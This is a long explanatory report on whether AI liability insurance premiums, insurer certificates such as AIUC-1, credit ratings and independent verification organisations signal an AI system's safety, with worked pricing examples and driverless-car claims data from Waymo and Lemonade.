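# Insurance premiums and credit ratings as public signals of safety

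## What AI insurance, insurer certification and credit ratings are

AI insurance is liability cover for losses that artificial intelligence systems cause. The market is young. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a few specialty insurers and many start-ups, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. Some of these firms also set tests for the systems they cover, and companies whose systems pass show customers a certificate. The closest precedent is the credit rating, a private firm's published grade of a borrower, which investors and regulators have used for decades as a quick way to judge risk.

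ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, tells customers that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests, earned a certificate called AIUC-1 and now carry insurance. Suppose a firm that manages rented flats wants an agent to answer tenants' calls at night, book repairs and perhaps agree small refunds. The certificate and the policy may be good evidence that the agent rarely misinforms callers, or they may show only that an insurer expects to collect more from this policy than it pays out. To tell which, the firm needs to know what the insurer promised to pay for, what the testers tried, and how closely the agent they tested resembles the one that will answer the phone.

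### How liability insurance works

A liability policy covers legal claims that others make against the policyholder. The premium is the price of the policy, usually for one year. The insurer promises to pay valid claims up to a maximum amount, called the limit. Most policies also have a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first.

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, defines comprehensive general liability insurance as cover for all business liabilities "unless specifically excluded in the policy contract". So until an insurer writes an AI exclusion, an ordinary business policy may cover an AI loss that nobody at the insurer considered when setting the price. A policy also has conditions, which the policyholder must meet to be paid. Trout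 notes that an insurer may refuse a claim if the policyholder broke the contract's terms by acting recklessly. Under a "claims-made" policy, the insurer pays only if both the event and the claim fall within the policy's term, so an error that surfaces two years later may not be covered.

Suppose the property firm buys a policy with a limit of $1 million and a deductible of $50,000. Its agent gives tenants wrong information about their leases, and they win $300,000. The firm pays $50,000 and the insurer pays $250,000. If the tenants win $5 million instead, the insurer pays $1 million and the firm owes the other $4 million. If the firm has only $2 million, it goes bankrupt and the tenants do not receive the remaining $2 million. If the loss falls under an exclusion, the insurer pays nothing, regardless of the loss's size.

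Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. An underwriter can assess each customer individually, as cyber insurers do when they examine a company's defences before insuring it. Or the underwriter can use class rating, charging by the average risk of a group, such as a sector or size of firm. Under pure class rating, a careful firm pays the same premium as a careless one in the same group. Underwriters must also watch for adverse selection, the tendency of people who face more risk than average to seek more insurance.

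The company whose name a customer sees may carry little of the loss. A managing general agent designs and sells policies for a commission, while other insurers carry most or all of the losses. Salesforce, in a glossary for insurance software, likens it to a broker with authority to underwrite and to bind the insurers it represents. In an arrangement called fronting, according to the NAIC, an insurer issues the policy and passes the entire risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, also for a commission. A captive insurer is set up by a parent company to insure the parent's own risks, so the money stays within the corporate group. In all of these cases an insurer stands behind the product, but the amount the named company would lose in a bad year differs greatly.

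### Developers, deployers and single agents

"Insured AI" can refer to three different kinds of contract. One covers the developer of a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Millions of people use such a model in ways its developer did not choose, and one flaw can affect all of those uses at once, so the possible losses are very large and hard to bound. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy as much cover as they need, and expects the largest AI companies to rely on captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure), which Google and Microsoft already have.

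Another kind of contract covers a firm that, like the property firm, deploys AI in its own business. The losses come mostly from that firm's customers and grow as it does more business. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reported one such product in November 2026. Cowbell's policy is for small and medium-sized businesses. It is designed to cover losses that fall outside standard cyber and general liability policies, as more standard policies exclude AI.

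The narrowest contract covers a single agent, meaning one product doing a described job. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, gave two examples when AIUC launched: a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. AIUC said its policies would cover both the vendor and the vendor's customers, at prices that reflect how safe the system is. It is worth checking that a contract does cover both, because if a policy names only the vendor, it pays for claims against the vendor, and the property firm could still need its own cover for claims by its tenants.

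An insurer's certificate is a statement that a system passed the tests or audit on which an insurer bases cover. The auditor and the issuer of the certificate may be different firms. For AIUC-1, the audit firm Sensiba says it writes the audit report and sends it to AIUC, which issues the certificate. A certificate is a record of how a system performed when it was tested, while a policy is a financial promise about the future. Sellers tend to present the two together, but a company could hold either without the other.

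### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's assessment of how likely a borrower is to pay what it owes. The borrower may be a company or a government, and agencies also rate individual securities, including those built from pools of loans. The *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes a typical scale from AAA down to D for default, with ratings of BBB- and above counting as "investment grade". The grades are mostly relative. An AAA bond should default less often than a BBB bond, but the letters do not stand for fixed probabilities. S&P Global's *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) makes the same point about S&P's own ratings. Some agencies consider only the chance of default, while others also consider how much an investor would lose. Ratings do not cover whether a security's price is fair or whether its holder could sell it quickly.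 The SEC tells investors to use ratings only as a supplement to their own research.

The largest rating agencies charge the borrowers and sellers whose debt they grade. This arrangement, called issuer-pays, gives an agency a reason to be generous to clients who could go elsewhere. Some smaller agencies charge subscribers, usually investors, but an investor who already holds a bond would like its grade to stay high. American law requires registered agencies to disclose and manage such conflicts, but bars the SEC from regulating the substance of the ratings or the methods behind them. Critics blame issuer-pays for the AAA grades that agencies gave to many loan-backed securities in the housing boom and later cut, often to below investment grade (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

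### Independent verification organizations

An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private body that a government licenses or approves to check AI systems or developers against safety standards. Much of the idea comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* describes a system in which the government authorizes a market of these bodies and AI companies choose whether to seek verification. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that separate parties build the AI, test it and set the standards, and that a company that passes earns "a trusted signal" and more legal clarity.

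Legislators have started to write the idea into law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot programme, from July 2027 to June 2030, in which IVOs will assess AI models. The state's consumer protection department may approve at most five IVOs. Each applicant must list the risks it intends to check for, propose an acceptable level for each, and explain how it will measure whether models stay within that level. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would instead have IVOs assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and handling of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Under both texts, an IVO risks losing its approval or licence, whereas an insurer that misjudges a covered risk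 has to pay claims.

### What a signal is, and three questions it might answer

Premiums, certificates, ratings and IVO verifications can all serve as signals. A signal is something observable that changes a reader's belief about something hidden. For example, a certificate may change the property firm's belief about how the agent will behave on ten thousand night-time calls, which the firm cannot see.

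How much a signal should change a reader's belief depends on how much more often it appears when the hidden fact is true than when it is false. Suppose half of 100 agents are safe enough for the property firm's purposes. If 90% of the safe agents and 30% of the unsafe ones earn a certificate, then 45 safe agents and 15 unsafe ones hold it, and a buyer who sees the certificate should raise their estimate that the agent is safe from 50% to 75%. If 90% of both groups earn it, the buyer learns nothing about safety from it. But buyers seldom know these pass rates, and a buyer may go from 50% to near certainty because the logo is familiar. The certificate is still a signal in the sense used here, because it changed a belief, whether or not the change was justified.

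It also matters which belief changes. Three questions are easy to run together.

How much an insurer expects to pay under a contract depends on the limit, the deductible, the exclusions and liability law, as well as on the AI system. If the property firm's insurer halved the limit, it would expect to pay less, even though the agent had not changed.

How much harm a system causes depends on all the resulting losses, whoever bears them and whatever the insurance contract covers. These include losses above the policy limit, losses the policy excludes, and injuries to people who will never sue. A harmful system can therefore be cheap to insure, and a nearly harmless one can be expensive if the insurer expects to spend heavily on lawyers defending weak claims or has too little experience with such systems to price them precisely.

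Autonomy is the extent to which an AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. An agent that drafts refunds for an employee to approve may cause very little harm partly because the employee catches its mistakes, so its good record reflects the work of both. To judge whether the agent can safely send refunds on its own, the firm needs to know how often the employee caught mistakes and how bad those mistakes would have been.

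Sellers and commentators readily move from one of these to another. ElevenLabs tells customers that certification and insurance will help them move from pilot projects to full deployment "with confidence", which goes directly from an insurer's willingness to pay to a decision about what to let the agent do. The consultant Neely (2026) is blunter in *AIUC $40m*: "The premium becomes the audit. An uninsurable agent is an undeployable one."

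### The argument in numbered premises

The worry about this way of thinking can be set out in four premises.

1. The signal is public. People outside the contract between insurer and policyholder can see the premium, the proof of insurance or the certificate.
2. People rely on it. Buyers, regulators or courts treat it as evidence of safety when they decide what to buy, what to permit or whom to blame.
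3. It omits the worst failures. Limits, exclusions or the scope of the tests leave out the most damaging things that the system could do. These include tail risk, meaning a very unlikely loss so large that it may exceed what any insurer or developer can pay.
4. Reliance reduces other checking. Because the signal exists, people examine the system less than they otherwise would. This effect is known as crowding out.

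If all four hold, a public insurance signal can leave a system's worst failures less examined than if there were no signal.

The argument could hold even if the insurer were careful and honest and priced every covered loss perfectly, because the problem lies in what the policy leaves out and in what readers do next. The most common reply to the comparison with credit ratings is that insurers, unlike rating agencies, lose money when they are wrong. That gives an insurer a reason to judge covered losses accurately, but it answers the third premise only if it also gives the insurer a reason to cover the worst failures, or at least to study them.

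The second and fourth premises are also separate claims. The property firm might rely on the certificate and still hire its own tester, in which case the certificate crowds out no checking. Lost checking matters here only if it could have found the failures that the signal omits. If neither the firm nor anyone else was going to test the agent, the certificate has not replaced any testing.

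## What a low insurance premium says about safety

An insurer prices a contract, and several things can lower that price, so a low premium doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is safer. Suppose the property firm is choosing between two agents, and one vendor pays half as much for insurance as the other. Many buyers would take the lower premium as a sign of the safer agent, much as a careful driver expects to pay less than one who keeps crashing. Buyers may also read premiums this way because AIUC has promised prices that reflect safety, as Fortune (2025) reported.

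In simplified form, a yearly premium P is

P = (1 + k) × E[min(cL, M)]

Here L is the total harm, in dollars, that the system causes to anyone in a year. The share of that harm that is both legally claimable and covered by the policy is c, and the policy's limit is M. The insurer pays the smaller of cL and M, and E is the probability-weighted average of that payment over everything that might happen in the year. The insurer then adds k, its charge for running costs, capital and profit. The formula ignores the deductible, which would lower the price further.

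Safety affects the premium only through L, which also depends on how much the system is used. An agent that answers 100 calls a year will usually cause less harm than the same agent answering 100,000. The other terms can lower the premium without any change to the system.

An exclusion lowers c, and so does any legal rule that makes claims hard to win. If a tenant suffers a loss but cannot prove that anyone was at fault, the insurer pays nothing. According to Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, many tort scholars think AI's decisions are so opaque that it will ordinarily be infeasible to prove negligence or a product defect when AI causes harm. For a related reason, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without liability will not make companies bear the costs they cause.

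An insurer can also lower c after selling the policy. Trout describes cyber cases in which lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, since written findings might become evidence of negligence. This made the insurer less likely to pay, but it also meant the company learned less about preventing the next breach. If AI insurers did the same, premiums could fall while harm rose.

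The charge k depends on competition and on whether customers' losses happen at the same time. Insurers trying to win a new line of business may accept a small k. To see the effect of linked losses, suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $5 million claim. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer expects one claim a year and will get more than five in a year less than once in a thousand years. If all 1,000 firms use the same underlying model and fail together, the expected cost is still $5 million a year, but it comes from a 0.1% chance of paying $5 billion. A prudent insurer would hold far more capital against linked failures and charge for it. The think tank CSIS judges in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly. A buyer who sees only P cannot tell how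 much of it is k.

### Two systems and one limit

The coverage limit can weaken the inference from price to safety the most. Suppose two systems each have a $5 million limit. Suppose also that c is 1, so every dollar of harm is legally payable and covered. This assumption favors the insurer's side of the argument.

System A has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, so its expected insured loss is $10,000 a year.

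System B has a 0.4% chance of a $1 million loss and a separate 0.1% chance of a $2 billion loss. The smaller loss adds $4,000 to the expected insured loss. The insurer pays at most $5 million, so the larger loss adds 0.1% of that, or $5,000, for a total of $9,000.

If k is 0.5, A costs $15,000 a year to insure and B costs $13,500, which is 10% less. But A's expected total harm is $10,000 and B's is about $2 million, 200 times as much. The more dangerous system has the lower premium even though the insurer knew every probability exactly and priced its own losses correctly.

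The ranking depends entirely on the limit.

| Limit | Expected insured loss, System A | Expected insured loss, System B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $5 million | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| $50 million | $10,000 | $54,000 |
| $2 billion | $10,000 | $2,004,000 |

A and B would cost the same to insure at a limit of $6 million. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialised AI policies at $25 million to $50 million. At $50 million, a buyer comparing premiums would see that B is riskier than A, but would think it about five times as risky when its expected harm is 200 times A's. If the insurer instead keeps the $5 million limit and excludes the catastrophe, B's expected insured loss falls to $4,000 and its premium to $6,000, less than half of A's.

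Once a loss exceeds the policy limit, its size makes no difference to the premium. If B's worst loss grew from $2 billion to $20 billion, the expected insured loss would still be $9,000. An essay in Noema argues that once damages would exhaust a company's assets and insurance, the company has no further financial reason to avoid making the harm worse. If B's developer eliminated the risk of catastrophe, it would prevent $2 million of expected harm every year but save only $7,500 in premium.

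The probability of a disaster does affect the premium. If B's chance of catastrophe doubled to 0.2%, its expected insured loss would rise to $14,000 and B would cost more to insure than A. So a premium can reflect how often disasters happen to some extent, provided the insurer can estimate it. Past claims will not help much with that estimate, because even 1,000 independent systems like B have a 37% chance of going a whole year without a catastrophe. Trout replies that insurers have managed with little data before. He reports that in the 1970s American nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved right to within an order of magnitude, while the latest government report had estimated one per 20,000. That is a good reason to take insurers' estimates of rare events seriously when they have studied them, but even an accurate estimate leaves the part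 of the loss above the policy limit out of the premium.

B's figures are invented, but losses far above the available cover do happen. CSIS says that OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. That settlement, over pirated books, is five times OpenAI's reported cover.

### Pricing by size and sector

Unlike the insurer in the example, real insurers have to estimate the probabilities, and the record in cyber insurance suggests that many do so crudely.

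In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the hope was that insurers would learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. The market grew, but insurers offered few such discounts. They had poor data because companies hid many incidents, and the data became outdated as attackers changed their methods. Insurers relied on long questionnaires to judge a customer's defences, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if some old accounts lacked it. Most insurers ended up basing the price on revenue and industry.

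In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff write that many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients, who could switch to a competitor with a less demanding process. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to put the same pressure on AI insurers.

Their main concern is that a company has less reason to invest in safety if it gets no discount for doing so. An equally serious problem is that outsiders can learn only a company's approximate revenue and sector from a premium set by class rating, and they probably knew both already.

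Premiums can also change a great deal when a customer's safety hasn't. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, an unforeseen surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. A policyholder with the same defences as the year before could have looked three times as risky, judging by its premium, because its insurer had learned more about the risk to all its customers.

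Schwarcz and Wolff predict that AI insurers will also price by size and sector, except in areas such as driverless cars, where crashes are visible and frequent. They made this forecast in 2025, before some of the current products existed. One of those products, Cowbell's policy for small businesses, is a partial counterexample because its underwriters consider much more than size and sector. The policy pays for "AI Incidents" such as an agent acting without required approval, and Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) says it will be available from January 1, 2027. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, the underwriters look at how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority the tools have and what controls govern them, alongside other information.

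An insurer that considers how much authority an agent has should charge less when an employee approves the agent's refunds. A low premium, like a good record, may therefore be partly due to the employee's review.

Applicants' answers may also be untrue. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, reports that most AI underwriting relies on questions about governance. It recalls that when applicants for cyber insurance said they used multi-factor authentication, half the time they had not deployed it properly. Cyber insurers later partly solved this problem by scanning customers' systems from outside. According to the article, this probably won't work for AI, because outsiders can't tell from a public chatbot what authority an agent has or who must approve its actions. Trout is more hopeful. He points out that insurers can have testers attack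 a live AI system and see what it does, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant.

Whether insurers charge safer firms less depends largely on what an examination costs compared with the policy. Suppose, ignoring k, that half the firms in a sector have expected claims of $4,000 a year and half have expected claims of $16,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $10,000 and breaks even. A rival could examine applicants and offer the careful ones a lower price, but only if each examination costs less than $6,000, the difference between the $10,000 price and a careful firm's expected claims. If examinations become cheap enough, the rival takes the careful firms, and the first insurer is left with firms that cost it $16,000 each and has to raise its price or start examining too.

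AI premiums run from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. An insurer can pay an engineer to spend a week attacking an agent if the premium is several hundred thousand dollars, but not if it is a few hundred. The premium on a large policy is therefore better evidence about safety than the premium on a small business policy, at least until automated testing is good and cheap enough for insurers to test small customers' agents as thoroughly.

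In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic about the market as a whole, and think worries about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning AI, and Abraham and Sharkey expect policies written specifically for AI to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the US.

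Abraham and Sharkey may well be right that companies will be able to buy cover, and their prediction is compatible with nearly everything Schwarcz and Wolff say. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that the price will distinguish a safe customer from an unsafe one, and their evidence comes from the same successful cyber insurance market. An insurer can make a good profit if it estimates the average risk of a thousand customers correctly, even if it misjudges almost every one of them. Trout accepts that this happened in cyber insurance but still defends crude pricing, because premiums that rise with the scale of deployment discourage companies from deploying too much. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two vendors of the same size. A market's growth doesn't bring better information by itself, either. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never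 developed the means to verify what customers told underwriters.

### Who can see the price

A premium can serve as a public signal only if people outside the contract can see it. For AI cover, they mostly cannot.

In the United States, "admitted" insurers are licensed by the state and, for many kinds of business policy, file their wording and rates with its insurance regulator. The public can look up many of these filings, which give a base rate, a multiplier for each class of business, and a range within which an underwriter may adjust the result. A reader could use these to estimate what a firm of a given size and sector would pay. The filings don't show what discount the underwriter gave a particular firm after assessing it, which is the part of the price that might reflect the firm's safety.

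Surplus-lines (non-admitted) insurers take on risks that admitted insurers decline. States generally let them set their own wording and prices, and the insurer, the broker and the customer keep the price private. Lloyd's of London, a market in which separately funded groups called syndicates each take a share of a risk, works in much the same way. Syndicates publish annual accounts, but not what each customer paid.

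New AI cover is mostly sold without public filings. Cowbell, for example, will sell its policy on a non-admitted basis, Bacudo reports. Insurers' refusals to cover AI do appear in public filings. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance seller Trades Coverage searched those filings up to July 31, 2026, and found thousands of AI exclusions but no admitted product to replace the lost cover. The public can therefore identify many of the insurers that have excluded AI, but almost nobody can look up the price of insuring it.

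Buyers see proof of insurance. The standard American form gives the insurer's name, the policy dates and the coverage limits, but not the price. A vendor may reveal its premium, but vendors with low premiums have the most reason to do so. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), by Gabriel Weil and co-authors, recommends a legal duty to insure for some AI uses, but even this would leave premiums private unless the law also required disclosure.

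In *Uncovering a Gatekeeper* (2006), the legal scholar Sean Griffith proposed such disclosure for directors' and officers' liability insurance, which pays when, for example, shareholders sue the people who run a company. He argued that the SEC should make listed companies publish the details of their policies, including the premium and the limit. Badly run companies attract more lawsuits, so insurers should charge them more, and investors could then use the premium as an outside estimate of how well a company is governed. The accounting researcher John Core had already found some evidence for this link in *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* (2000), which used premiums disclosed by Canadian companies and found that weaker governance tended to go with higher premiums. The SEC did not adopt Griffith's proposal.

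Griffith was right to ask for the terms as well as the price. If B's vendor published only its $13,500 premium, readers would think B safer than A. If it also published the $5 million limit, a careful reader could see that the premium doesn't reflect losses above that amount, but would still not know that a $2 billion loss was possible. For AI, the vendor would also need to publish the exclusions.

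The comparison with directors' insurance makes AI insurance premiums look more informative than they are, for two reasons. Shareholder lawsuits are public and fairly common, so directors' insurers have decades of claims to learn from. Investors also care about much the same problems that directors' insurance covers, whereas a tenant or a regulator may care most about harm that an AI policy excludes. Publishing premiums and limits would also change behaviour. Claimants could see how much they can hope to collect, and a vendor that knows buyers compare premiums could lower its own by cutting its limit or accepting a larger deductible. Readers could catch this only by checking the terms every time.

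### When insurers refuse

Insurers and their lawyers use the term "silent AI" for the cover of AI risks that ordinary business policies give by default. An insurer that never considered AI has charged nothing for it, so the premium on a silent policy does not reflect any judgement of the customer's AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk sits in such policies.

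Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly in their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). The broadest excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Some insurers use broader wording. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) gives an example that excludes any claim "in any way involving" a policyholder's actual or alleged use of the technology.

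The exclusions spread quickly. In *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, Rosanes (2026) reports that Trades Coverage counted 4,078 filing records across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The records are state-level, so one insurer can account for many of them. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April they included Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG, according to Rosanes.

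State regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damages, The Information reported in April 2026. PYMNTS names Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states that approved the most. These approvals allow insurers to use certain wording and are not a government judgment on AI. State insurance regulators oversee insurers' solvency and protect consumers, and CSIS points out that they do not generally direct which risks insurers accept.

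A filing also doesn't mean that an insurer applies the exclusion to every customer. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), thinks the filings are likely a prelude to adoption, and that the extent of use may not become clear until policies come up for renewal. In September most insurers were still silent on AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Some of the industry also opposes sweeping exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

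Insurers could exclude AI simply because they do not understand it, so the exclusions do not by themselves show that AI is dangerous. Suppose half of all agents have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 million claim and half have a 5% chance. Vendors know which kind they have, but the insurer does not. The average chance is 2.55%, so the insurer offers a year's cover for $25,500. Vendors of the safer agents expect only $1,000 of claims and refuse to pay that much. Vendors of the riskier agents buy the cover, and each costs the insurer $50,000 on average. If the insurer cannot find a way to tell the agents apart, it may exclude them all, including the safer half.

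Much of the evidence suggests that insurers refuse to cover AI at least partly because they cannot assess the risk. CSIS considers the most basic obstacle to be that insurers cannot see which models customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised controls exist. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, points to sparse records of what agents did and to behaviour that varies from one run to the next. Some insurers do offer cover after examining a system, which suggests that refusals are not based only on knowledge that AI is dangerous. CSIS gives the example of an AI mortgage-screening tool whose performance Munich Re insures after evaluating it.

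Some evidence also points to danger. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI were likely to increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. This is weak evidence, since claims will rise with use even if each use becomes safer. Lyons gives a better reason for concern. A badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line can pass an entire defective run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. This risk comes from how AI fails, so insurers would worry about it even if they had perfect records. It may also help explain why coverage limits stay low even at insurers that examine the systems.

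The breadth of the exclusions matters more to the property firm than the reason behind them. The main ISO form applies equally to a tool that drafts advertisements and an agent that can send payments. A refusal that covers every system in a category cannot help a buyer choose among them. A refusal made after an insurer had examined a particular agent would be much better evidence, but insurers and vendors rarely publicise those. Insurers often ask applicants whether another insurer has turned them down, and the property firm could ask its vendor the same question.

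## Driverless cars, where claims data are plentiful

Insurers know far more about car crashes than about AI agents, so driverless cars are the best available test of whether insurance data can show that an autonomous system is safe. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared its insurance claims with those of human drivers and published the counts. Lemonade, an online insurer, halved its price for miles that a Tesla drives itself. Waymo's comparison is much better evidence of safety than Lemonade's discount, though news readers could take either as an insurer's endorsement.

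### Waymo's claims record

Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) compares liability claims against Waymo's driverless cars with those expected for human drivers. Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, worked with Waymo to count the claims from 25.3 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. People make liability claims against a driver they blame, so the researchers used claims as a rough measure of the crashes for which Waymo was at fault. They then used Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving to estimate how many claims human drivers would have generated over the same distance.

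| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction compared with newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 90% |

The last column compares Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have features such as automatic emergency braking. Without that comparison, it would be harder to tell whether some of Waymo's advantage came from newer cars rather than better driving.

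Two injury claims is a small number, and both were still open when Waymo announced the results. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Waymo and human drivers. On the usual statistical assumptions, a count of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of up to about seven claims over that distance, which is still more than 70% below the human figure of 26.

Both companies stood to gain from a good result. Waymo sells the rides, and Ali Shahkarami of Swiss Re said insurance data could help "support widespread adoption" of the technology. An earlier study by the same partners covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims. Three of its six authors, Gode, Chen and Victor, also co-wrote Waymo's own crash research. Waymo says the larger study is still under peer review. These ties are a reason to want outside confirmation. The Insurance Institute for Highway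 Safety, a research body funded by insurers, provided some in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers.

Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. They include crashes regardless of fault, rather than insurance claims. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% reduction implies about three such crashes instead of an expected 58.

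Waymo also publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can see where its cars do less well, which they could not learn from an insurance premium. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it.

### Lemonade's discount for Teslas

On January 21, 2026, Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about 50% less per mile when the car's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system was on. The discount began in Arizona and Oregon, and Lemonade added Colorado in June. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended it to Teslas with an older computer, which run a version of the software called FSD V14 Lite. FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, although Lemonade sells the policy as "Autonomous Car" insurance.

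Tesla lets Lemonade connect to a customer's car and see which miles it drove with FSD on. According to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026), Lemonade also uses Tesla's vehicle data in its models for predicting risk. Lemonade bases the size of its discount on its interpretation of Tesla's safety data, as Recamara (2026) reports in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*. So the discount makes FSD look safe, but the evidence behind it came largely from Tesla.

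Lemonade presented the discount as a finding about safety. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the lower rates reflect "what the data shows to be significantly reduced risk". Lemonade also said it expected to cut prices further as Tesla updated the software. Some of the press accepted this. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut* said that an insurer committing real money to a technology's safety "cuts through the noise". Phillips (2026), in *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile a Tesla*, wrote that Lemonade had looked at the crash data and put "real money" behind Elon Musk's claim that the system could save lives.

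The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was investigating the same system. On December 3, 2025, seven weeks before Lemonade's announcement, it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) about possible traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged. NHTSA had opened that investigation after reports of cars running red lights and driving against traffic. The investigation covered an estimated 2.88 million vehicles, and the opening notice listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA had begun a separate investigation in October 2024 into how FSD copes with poor visibility. It had recorded nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it upgraded that case to an engineering analysis.

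The investigations do not prove Lemonade wrong. NHTSA's notices don't say how far the cars drove, so we can't tell whether 58 incidents is a high rate. But the investigations do show that an insurer's data can miss incidents, because 44 of the 58 involved no crash and probably gave insurers nothing to pay. For example, a car that runs a red light at an empty junction costs its insurer nothing, but a safety investigator would want to know why it happened.

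The discount could also be correct without FSD making anyone safer. Suppose claims cost an insurer 2 cents a mile on highways and 10 cents a mile in cities, whether or not FSD is on. If drivers do three quarters of their FSD miles on highways, those miles cost 4 cents each on average. If they do only a quarter of their manual miles on highways, those cost 8 cents. The insurer can charge half as much for FSD miles without losing money, even though the whole difference comes from where people use the system. Drivers may also take over when the road gets difficult, so that some of the riskiest miles would be counted as manual.

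The 50% discount is also relative to Lemonade's own price for manual driving. Recamara cites an average insurance cost of $4,149 a year for a Tesla and $2,513 for all vehicles. Teslas cost more to insure mostly because they are expensive to repair. Half of $4,149 is only 17% less than the average for all vehicles. Lemonade may also be accepting a lower profit per customer to win Tesla owners.

Not all insurers think the data are good enough for such discounts. NAMIC, an American association of mutual insurers, said insurers still needed credible data on how often automated cars crash, why, and what the damage costs before they could price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Lemonade may have better data than NAMIC's members, since it can see when FSD is on. It could settle much of the argument by publishing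 its miles and claims with FSD on and off, separated by type of road.

### Why car claims are informative, and what AI agents lack

Waymo's comparison required enough similar events to count. Human drivers would have generated 104 claims over 25.3 million miles, so a large difference would be hard to miss. The comparison also required mileage data, which make different drivers' records comparable. Researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because they had no mileage data for its competitors (Carrier Management, 2026).

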